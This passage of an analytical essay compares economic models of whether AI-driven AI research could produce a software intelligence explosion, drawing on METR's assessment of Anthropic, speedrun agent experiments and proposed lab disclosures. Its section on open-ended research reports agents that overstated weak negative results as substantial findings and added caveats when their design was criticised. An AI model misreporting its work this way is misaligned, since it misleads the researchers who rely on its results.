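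The most relevant measure of efficiency is the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A study used the prices of openly available models to estimate a 3.2-fold annual improvement, or a continuous rate of 1.17. Because the study covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli gives its estimate only half the weight and splits the other half equally among the language-model estimate of Ho and colleagues (0.99), the image-recognition estimate (0.92) and the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale (0.09). The weighted average is 0.92, and dividing it by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

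Nobody has a historical series for the share of research tasks that AI can do, so Tadepalli derives its growth from METR's time horizons. The derivation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that people spend on tasks below that length. To estimate how this fraction changes, Tadepalli uses the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's test suite. Above four hours, the share of working time in longer tasks falls roughly as a power of the length:

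human-only share = constant × horizon^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining work. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Following Whitfill and colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software. Multiplying 1.31, 1.93 and 0.46 gives 1.16, so software alone cuts the human-only share to about a third of its previous value each year. Dividing 1.16 by 0.39 × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45.

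The power of 1.31 is based on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR's suite is not a representative sample of AI research. Starting the fit at one hour lowers the power to 0.52, while using data on real programming work raises it to 1.87. Even so, capability returns stay above 1 when any single input is moved to the unfavourable end of Tadepalli's range. Efficiency returns are less robust, because including experimental compute among the research inputs raises the growth of those inputs to 1.15 a year and lowers efficiency returns to 0.8.

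Anthropic's data suggest that the rule for converting horizons into tasks could be badly wrong. The company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. It has published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the data to estimate capability. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By March, METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to a share of 82% on Tadepalli's fitted curve.

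Part of this gap comes from definitions. A time horizon requires only a 50% success rate on self-contained tasks that a program can score, and Anthropic's category excludes work in which people guide the AI more closely. The calibration also depends on how fast the human-only share shrinks, not on its level. But Anthropic's share shrank more slowly than the fitted curve implies. It fell from 99% to 74% in five months, a continuous rate of about 0.7 a year, compared with 2.5 for the curve before the adjustment for compute. With Anthropic's rate and the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would be just under 1. Five months of data from one company is too little to replace the estimate of 3.45, and automation may speed up from such a low base, but the data make high returns to capability less certain than the calibration suggests.

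### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates.

| Result | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Capability alone was sufficient in 37% of draws, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. A forecaster who checked only one condition would therefore overstate how often the model explodes. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, so the speed of efficiency progress is the most important unknown in the model.

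The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and the paper states that it is not the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would change the share. For example, using only the estimate based on running costs would raise central efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.36, well above the threshold. The data are also noisy and come from different periods. The staff growth data go back to late 2022, but the figures for running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025.

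The draws also depend on the model's structure being right. A shortage of experimental compute could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. On the other hand, the model does not separately represent AI with better research taste than any human, since it counts superhuman work on a task only as higher efficiency. It also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so Tadepalli's objection to adding up students until they equal Alec Radford still applies at that level. Tadepalli considers the model unsuitable for research that AI has fully automated.

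### Improvements within reach

In Tadepalli's model, AI labour keeps producing as long as the company has work for it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question this in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare AI software to a tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. Humans can pick apples at any height, but AI agents can reach only the lower ones. For the same money, agents pick faster than humans until the lower branches are bare, after which hiring more agents achieves nothing.

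Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A the money spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which that money finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is:

remaining = q × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − q) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Both humans and agents reduce the first term, which covers the low apples. Only humans reduce the second.

Suppose 1,000 improvements remain and agents can find 400 of them. A year's budget gives r_H = 0.1 if spent on humans and r_A = 1 if spent on agents. Agents working alone find 253 improvements in the first year, 93 in the second, 34 in the third and 13 in the fourth. Humans working alone find 95, 86, 78 and 70. The humans' total passes the agents' after about five years, because the agents can never find more than 400. A company that wanted the most improvements for its money would spend its budget on agents for the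 first 1.8 years and on humans after that.

With a thousand times as many agents, the company finds nearly all of the 400 in less than two days, but even a million times as many couldn't find more than 400. In Tadepalli's model, extra AI labour speeds up research for as long as it remains. In this example, it produces a single jump, and progress then depends on humans until a new AI model can find what the current agents can't.

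That jump is smaller the more humans have already found. Cunningham and Shetty connect their model to the general law by assuming that A is proportional to [ln(1/remaining)]^(1/β). If β is 0.25, as in the shared calibration, and agents can reach 40% of all improvements, A rises ninefold when humans have already found half of them, but only 1.5-fold when humans have found 99%.

This model can also produce an explosion in a second version, where each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach and those apples make the next generation taller. Suppose one generation reaches 10 percentage points higher than the last, and each later step keeps the same ratio to the one before it. If the extra apples raise the next generation's reach by another 12 points, the steps keep growing. If they raise it by only 6, the steps shrink and the whole sequence adds 25 points. Progress sustains itself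 only where the tree has enough apples just above the agents' present reach. Nobody can calculate in advance whether it does, because that depends on improvements nobody has found yet.

A smooth record of progress is weak evidence against apple-picking, because total progress could look smooth even if each model brings only a single jump. Companies release models often and keep improving the tools around them, and each human discovery can give agents something new to refine.

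### Evidence from agents

Cunningham and Shetty's main example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Over 77 records since May 2024, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and AI companies have since adopted it for models thousands of times larger. AI systems contributed to only four records. Two of their improvements, using a faster library call and merging two chip operations, cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

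In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a similar experiment, autoresearch. Over about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes to a training program that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the gains were real and that he had missed them. Most of the helpful changes adjusted numerical settings, and he found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

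From such cases, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied problem by as much as a week to a month of professional work. A second run would add less, because the first would have found the easiest improvements. The cases are better evidence that agents can make only limited progress than that their progress stops completely, because a two-day experiment can't show what the same agent would have found in a month.

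*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a later, longer test in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. After about 10,000 runs, Opus needed 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990. The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but they failed to improve on the baseline when the rules required original ideas. They also relied on new human records to keep progressing. These results closely fit the apple-picking model, including its prediction that agents get further when they start from better human work.

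Newer models fit less well. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, this time without internet access. The runs started at 3,290 steps, and the human record had meanwhile fallen to 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
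| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |

The differences between models are consistent with each generation achieving better results. GPT-5.5 did far worse than in the earlier experiment, where it reached 2,950 steps, but there it could read human proposals and had much more time. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and none matched the human record.

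Fable 5, however, kept making progress after a quick initial jump. It removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so. Its returns fell sharply, to fewer than 40 steps a day, but were still well above zero when the run ended after almost nine days. The best models also returned to ideas that had failed earlier, because a change that was useless in one version of the program sometimes helped in another. Fable 5 even found pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. In the apple-picking equation, each improvement has a fixed value and height, so the equation can't describe discoveries that bring others within reach.

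The test mostly measures rediscovery, since the winning methods resembled published ones that the models may have seen in training. It therefore can't show how far Fable 5 would get beyond what human researchers have already found. It also did not include GPT-6 Astra. In a later note for METR (July 2026), Cunningham and Whitfill listed several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including AI abilities that help with only some kinds of research. They did not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

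### What a human record leaves out

When humans do all the research, both models reduce to the general law. In Tadepalli's formula, f is then zero, so research capacity equals H whatever the value of σ. The speed at which AI would take over tasks also has no effect, so the made-up record fits equally well whether each tenfold gain in software would cut the human-only share by 37% or 90%, although one value leads to a fizzle and the other to an explosion. Tadepalli treats the real record in the same way, assuming that AI supplied only a small part of research during the calibration period, so capability has to be estimated from time horizons instead of past software progress.

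In the apple-picking equation, setting x_A to zero makes q disappear:

remaining = e^(−r_H x_H)

Humans find the improvements that agents could make at the same rate as those that agents couldn't, so human progress looks the same whether q, the share agents could have found, is 10% or 90%. Nor can q be estimated from a list of past inventions without working out which ones an agent could have made. The size of a gain is a poor guide to this, because an obvious change can produce a large gain. For example, upgrading a standard software library saved 8% in one of the speedrun's records, as much as a human contributor gained by adapting an idea from image recognition.

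Data from 2025 and 2026 include a growing amount of AI work, but human and AI effort are hard to separate. The same agents speed up human researchers and replace them on some tasks, while new models arrive every few months and laboratories keep adding compute. A faster pace over those years could mean that each new model was taking the easy gains within its reach, or that the share of tasks only humans can do was shrinking fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

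## What observations could tell the forms apart

The forms in the table below fit the 2012–2024 record about equally well. The forecasts use the shared calibration (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), and in them labour grows in proportion to the software level after the jump. Only the rising-returns row starts from a different value, labour-only returns of 0.9.

| Form | What it assumes | Forecast for the thousandfold increase | What would count against it |
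|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponent | Each doubling of A makes the next one harder by the same factor | 7.9× the pace at first; thousandfold gain in 8 months; infinite in 2.3 years | Returns that fall as software improves |
| Straight-line fall in returns | Each doubling lowers returns by the same amount, to zero 11 orders of magnitude up | 7.9×; thousandfold gain in 9 months; back to the old pace after 3.5 years | Level returns over several orders of magnitude |
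| Rising returns | Each better system helps research more than the last | 7.9×; thousandfold gain in 10 months; infinite in under 2 years | New models that add no more to research than earlier ones did |
| Ceiling on A | Returns hold until software nears a limit 11 orders of magnitude up | 7.9×; thousandfold gain in 8 months; close to the limit in 21 months | Efficiency gains beyond the supposed limit |
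| Scarce compute (ρ = −0.2) | Labour replaces compute only poorly | 4.1×; thousandfold gain in 2.9 years; back to the old pace after 3.5 years | Labour that stays as useful when compute per researcher falls |
| Replaceable compute (σ = 2.58) | Labour replaces compute easily | 32×; infinite in about a month | A severe slowdown when researchers lose compute |
| Logarithmic returns | Each tenfold rise in effort adds a fixed amount to the pace | 3.1×; thousandfold gain in 23 months; little acceleration afterwards | Successive tenfold rises that each multiply the pace by the same factor |
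| Ceiling on parallel work | Present methods can use ten times present effort, and the limit rises slowly | 4.0×; thousandfold gain in 18 months; infinite in 11 years | A pace that keeps rising past that limit under unchanged methods |
| Minimum research cycle | No cycle takes less than three months | 7.9×; thousandfold gain in 9 months; never infinite | Cycles that keep shortening as software improves |
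| Human-only tasks | AI can do half of all research tasks at first | 1.7×; thousandfold gain in 2.5 years; infinite in 4.9 years | Large gains from extra AI labour while people still do half the tasks |
| Improvements within reach | Agents find only what their ability allows | One jump, then only human progress until a better model arrives | A single model that keeps finding improvements at a steady cost |

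### How large a surge would have to be

With compute fixed, a small increase in labour has almost the same effect under every form. The next table gives the immediate rise in the pace of progress for labour increases of different sizes.

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 | Logarithmic returns | Ceiling on parallel work | AI can do half the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |
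| 10 | 2.0× | 1.8× | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| 100 | 4.0× | 2.9× | 1.5× | 2.4× | 4.0× | 1.7× |
| 1,000 | 7.9× | 4.1× | 1.5× | 3.1× | 4.0× | 1.7× |

Observers can detect these differences only if they can measure a change of pace precisely enough. One of the best recent measurements comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on a capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction.

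If a laboratory measured the effect of a tenfold surge that precisely and found that the pace had doubled, it could just about rule out ρ = −1, but none of the values in the other columns. Telling ρ = 0 from ρ = −0.2 would take roughly a hundredfold surge. METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and an error that large would raise the required surge to about 350-fold. The long-run estimates of A are even less precise. If the pace before and after the surge each had the error of Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, labour would have to rise more than 2,000-fold.

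If the parallel exponent λ is unknown, a single surge can't distinguish a shortage of compute from a different λ. A tenfold surge doubles the pace both when ρ = 0 and λ = 0.6 and when ρ = −0.2 and λ = 0.68. A second tenfold surge would help, because it would double the pace again in the first case but multiply it by only 1.7 in the second.

An initial surge in the pace of progress, however large, can't distinguish forms that differ only in how returns change later. The pace rises 7.9-fold on the first day whether the form assumes a constant exponent, a straight-line fall in returns, or a distant ceiling. The forecasts would clearly diverge only after software had improved by several orders of magnitude with compute fixed, which is too late for a warning.

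### Experiments that change the mix of inputs

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more to the debate than further analysis of existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes.

Cutting a team's compute to a hundredth of its usual level raises the ratio of labour to compute as much as hiring a hundred times as many researchers would. On the shared calibration, the cut slows progress 4.0-fold at ρ = 0, 5.4-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 10.5-fold at ρ = −1. The experiment needs several compute budgets because more than one function can fit a single slowdown. For example, Greenblatt's guess that researchers would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute fits the Cobb-Douglas function if λ is 1 and compute has a weight of 0.4, but it fits equally well with ρ at about −0.6 if λ is 0.6 and the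 inputs have equal weights.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour too, but expect such an experiment to be expensive. As a much cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would directly test the Cobb-Douglas function. If ρ is 0, the effect of doubling both inputs equals the two separate effects multiplied together, whatever λ is. If the inputs are complements, the effect of doubling both is larger than that product.

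Unfortunately, the expected difference is too small for any manager to guess. On the shared calibration, the effect of doubling both inputs exceeds the product of the separate effects by 1.5% at ρ = −0.2 and by 7% at ρ = −1. Asking about tenfold increases would raise these differences to 17% and 94%, but people have never experienced such increases.

As a middle course, a laboratory could replace human labour with AI agents, setting one, ten or a thousand of them to work on the same problem with the same compute for experiments. Progress might level off either because the agents run short of experiments or because they have found everything within their ability. The laboratory could tell these apart by also varying the compute and the AI model. If more experimental compute restarts progress, compute was the limit, but if only a better AI model does, the apple-picking model is closer to the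 truth.

Ho and Whitfill also want tests of whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones. The results would help show whether better software reduces the compute that useful experiments need. If it does, even a negative ρ need not stop an explosion. Chan and colleagues find the present evidence mixed. Testing this at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

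A third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Earlier studies relied on published models, whose algorithms and data changed together. An experiment could instead train old and new algorithms on both old and new data. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most of the gain came from data, but the kind of data also matters. Cunningham and colleagues say that filtering raw training text appears to give a one-time boost, which would suggest falling returns. Companies may find it easier to keep expanding post-training data, which AI systems could help produce. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because researchers may still interpret the results with the wrong model.

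### Spending shares as AI labour grows

Company accounts could reveal ρ sooner than measurements of progress. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the CES function implies:

labour's share / compute's share = α/(1 − α) × (L/K)^ρ

Labour's share of research spending includes salaries and the cost of running AI researchers, while compute's share covers compute for experiments. Suppose the two shares start equal and labour then grows tenfold relative to compute. Labour's share stays at 50% if ρ is 0, falls to 39% if ρ is −0.2 and falls to 9% if ρ is −1. After a thousandfold increase, it is 20% at ρ = −0.2 and 0.1% at ρ = −1. The pace of progress after the tenfold increase differs by only 8% between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2, so it is much easier to tell these values apart from spending shares.

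The signal depends on companies adjusting their spending quickly. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares are informative even if companies adjust slowly, because the shares still reflect what a company believes another researcher or chip is worth. But if a company has a mistaken belief about σ, its accounts would appear to support that belief.

Early figures on AI labour can also mislead. OpenAI stated that the share of research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months, so the share was at most 1% at the start. All the forms predict a steep rise from almost nothing when agents first become useful. Learning about ρ would require adding AI labour to human labour and comparing the total with spending on experiments over time. Laboratories don't publish the necessary spending figures, and Cunningham and colleagues found no price index suited to research, where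 wages rise while compute rapidly gets cheaper.

### The rate of efficiency progress

Tadepalli takes the task model as given and asks which measurement would do most to settle whether an explosion follows. Using the random draws behind the 49% figure, Tadepalli fixes one input at a time at a known value and calculates how much this reduces the variance in the outcome on average.

| Input learned exactly | Share of the uncertainty it removes |
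|---|---|
| Efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research labour | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

The remaining 31% disappears only if one knows both efficiency progress and the other inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

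Efficiency progress matters most because the central estimate of its returns, 1.07, is so close to the threshold, and because the sources disagree by more than a factor of ten. Prices are a poor measure of this progress. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Companies can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which looks like an efficiency gain although it uses more compute in training. A laboratory could remove much of this confusion by publishing the compute that successive models need to reach the same score, along with the compute used to train them.

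Such data would show whether the supply of AI labour can grow faster than research gets harder, which matters for every form in which labour grows with software. They would not show whether a shortage of experiments would limit that labour, because the model leaves experiments out. The 45% is a share of the uncertainty within one form and does not include the chance that the form itself is wrong.

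### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach and avoid choosing a form for how AI contributes to research. They ask how strongly the feedback loop runs at present. In their September 2026 calibration, progress accelerates by itself if:

returns to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit rise in ln A > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rise in research effort per point is a continuous rate. They set the returns to research at 1 and take the third term, 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and index scores. With that value, doubling A adds about 4.5 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, those points together double it, and with returns of 1, doubling effort is just enough to double A again. The threshold is therefore about 15%. They estimate that the current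 value is about 9% and probably rising, based on the reported fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic.

The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the returns to research. It equals 1 divided by the product of 6.5 and those returns, so with the shared calibration's returns of 2.4 it would be only about 6%, and the loop would already be strong enough. The 9% figure also ignores compute for experiments, which did not become four times as productive. If labour has a weight of one half, the fourfold gain only doubles research effort, and the figure falls to about 4% per point. With a weight of one third, it falls to about 3%.

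Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle term without surveys. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a number for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Two separate studies of earlier models suggest 0.15 to 0.3 for that number. At 0.3, the loop would reach the 15% threshold only when AI labour took up about half of all research spending, and at 0.15 it could not reach the threshold. The number may be considerably higher for current systems.

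To improve the calibration, they ask laboratories to publish data that outsiders cannot obtain. Several of these data would also help researchers choose between the forms.

| Data requested from laboratories | What the data would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at several training scales | How much past progress depended on larger training runs |
| Spending on people, experiments and running AI researchers | How easily labour replaces compute |
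| Progress per dollar from agents, from people and from mixed teams | Whether agents run out of improvements within their reach |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How far human-only tasks hold research back |
| A randomised trial of how much a more capable model helps researchers | Whether returns are rising or falling |

Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports of this kind. They note that existing disclosure rules either don't properly cover the use of AI inside laboratories or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

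### Reported speed-ups in 2026

METR's assessment is the most detailed outside check so far. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny, the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate falls to 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models are included. METR suggests the two estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

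METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If AI is responsible for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it alone raised the overall pace about 1.7-fold. If software supplied half of earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software progress must have sped up about 2.4-fold. Under the shared calibration, that takes roughly 20 times as much research labour at ρ = 0 and 37 times as much at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −1 no amount of labour is enough, because software progress can never speed up more than 1.5-fold.

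This is evidence against a very strong shortage of compute, but it is not decisive. With METR's lower figure of 1.3, AI's contribution is small enough that ρ = −1 remains possible. Anthropic's compute for experiments was presumably growing too, which would have eased any shortage. The lack of a visible bottleneck is also only weak evidence against milder shortages, since a tenfold rise in labour produces nearly the same acceleration at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

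Researchers also disagree about how much extra labour it takes to double AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would require about ten times the productivity gain Anthropic observed, or roughly 40-fold. The essay calls this far too high and guesses that speeding up labour fivefold would be enough. The general law can produce most of this range without any change in its exponents. At ρ = 0, doubling software progress takes ten times the labour, but doubling overall progress takes 39 times the labour if half of that progress comes from growing compute, because software then has to improve three times as fast. One can therefore infer little about σ from an observed doubling without knowing what doubled and how much labour went in.

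Staff surveys are a weak way to measure that labour. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how employees used its model provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was a problem, and earlier METR research had shown that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such questions. Counts of output are ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* for an eightfold rise, between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, in the code each engineer adds per day. If research progress only doubled over the same period, the remaining tasks may be holding it back, as the task model predicts, or engineers may be adding code that matters less.

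The headline figures may overstate how broad the acceleration is. Epoch AI compared different curves on four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in those fields, and companies have trained their models heavily on such problems. The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no clear speed-up, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This pattern would fit a growth spurt confined to work that is easy to check, but it would also fit a one-off benefit from a new training method, with no feedback loop.

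Forecasts from the same evidence depend on which form the forecaster extrapolates. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The company told investors it might imminently meet this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Under logarithmic returns, or with a shortage of compute, the same doubling could be most of the acceleration that AI labour will ever provide.

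### Agents on open-ended research

Most tests of AI researchers use problems that a program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that a program can't score. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

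The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions close to the human authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software tools produced nearly all the same failures.

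The most useful detail for choosing between forms is that both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also had hours to spare, so a shortage of AI labour did not hold them back. More of the same labour would probably have achieved little, as the task model and the apple-picking model predict. The result is not evidence about how easily labour replaces compute once AI can do every task, or about whether returns fall as software improves.

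Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Better models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with models including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Much better results on the same kind of question would suggest that human-only tasks are a temporary obstacle, while improvement only on the engineering would suggest a more lasting one.

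### Why a local measurement cannot rule out a later bottleneck

Measuring the loop's present strength gives the slope of a curve at one point, and curves with the same slope there can bend differently afterwards. On the shared calibration, labour-only returns before the surge are 1.2 whether ρ is 0, −0.2 or −1. They are also 1.2 with logarithmic returns, a distant ceiling, or a limit on parallel work that nobody has reached yet. Even a perfect measurement before the surge would therefore put all of these forms above the threshold.

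The forms then forecast very different futures. At ρ = −1, acceleration ends once labour has grown by 40% relative to compute, and at ρ = −0.2 it ends once labour has grown 5.4-fold relative to compute. Under the straight-line fall in returns, it ends when software has improved 68-fold, and with ρ = 0 and a constant exponent it never ends.

Measuring returns repeatedly is far more informative than measuring them once. After a tenfold increase in labour, returns would still be 1.2 at ρ = 0, but 0.93 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.22 at ρ = −1. A drop in measured returns would reveal a coming bottleneck earlier than the pace of progress would, because the pace would have risen in all three cases. Even a long series of steady measurements would only cover the range of labour and software that a company had already reached, and a limit could lie just beyond it.

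Conversely, a loop below the threshold today can cross it later if each new model contributes more to research than the last. In the task model, this can happen if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat their 9% as a value to track over time.

### Averaging over forms as well as parameters

Forecasters usually express their uncertainty by choosing one formula and drawing its parameters at random, but those draws never include other formulas. Under a constant exponent, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.9 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain from two years to 80 days. Switching to a different formula by changing ρ from 0 to −0.2, with λ held at 0.6, lengthens that time from eight months to 2.9 years.

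A forecaster who accepted Tadepalli's 49% probability of an explosion, but saw an even chance that a shortage of experiments would prevent one, should lower the estimate to about 25%. Accounting for other factors it omits, such as research taste better than any human's, could raise it again.

The 2012–2024 record can't supply the weights for such an average, because forms that fit it equally well keep whatever weights they had before. New evidence would shift the weights, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a forecaster considers ρ = 0, ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −1 equally likely, and then labour rises tenfold with compute fixed and the pace rises 1.9-fold, measured with the same error as METR's estimate. The probabilities become about 45% each for ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2, and about 10% for ρ = −1. The measurement makes ρ = −1 much less likely but doesn't help distinguish the other two, even though their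 forecasts for the thousandfold gain differ by more than two years. A forecast that gives the result for each form alongside the average lets readers apply their own weights.

Averaging also has to allow for several limits applying at once. A laboratory could run short of compute, depend on people for some tasks and need three months for each training run, in the same year. If each of four limits had a 20% chance of halting an acceleration, and the chances were independent, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of them halted it.
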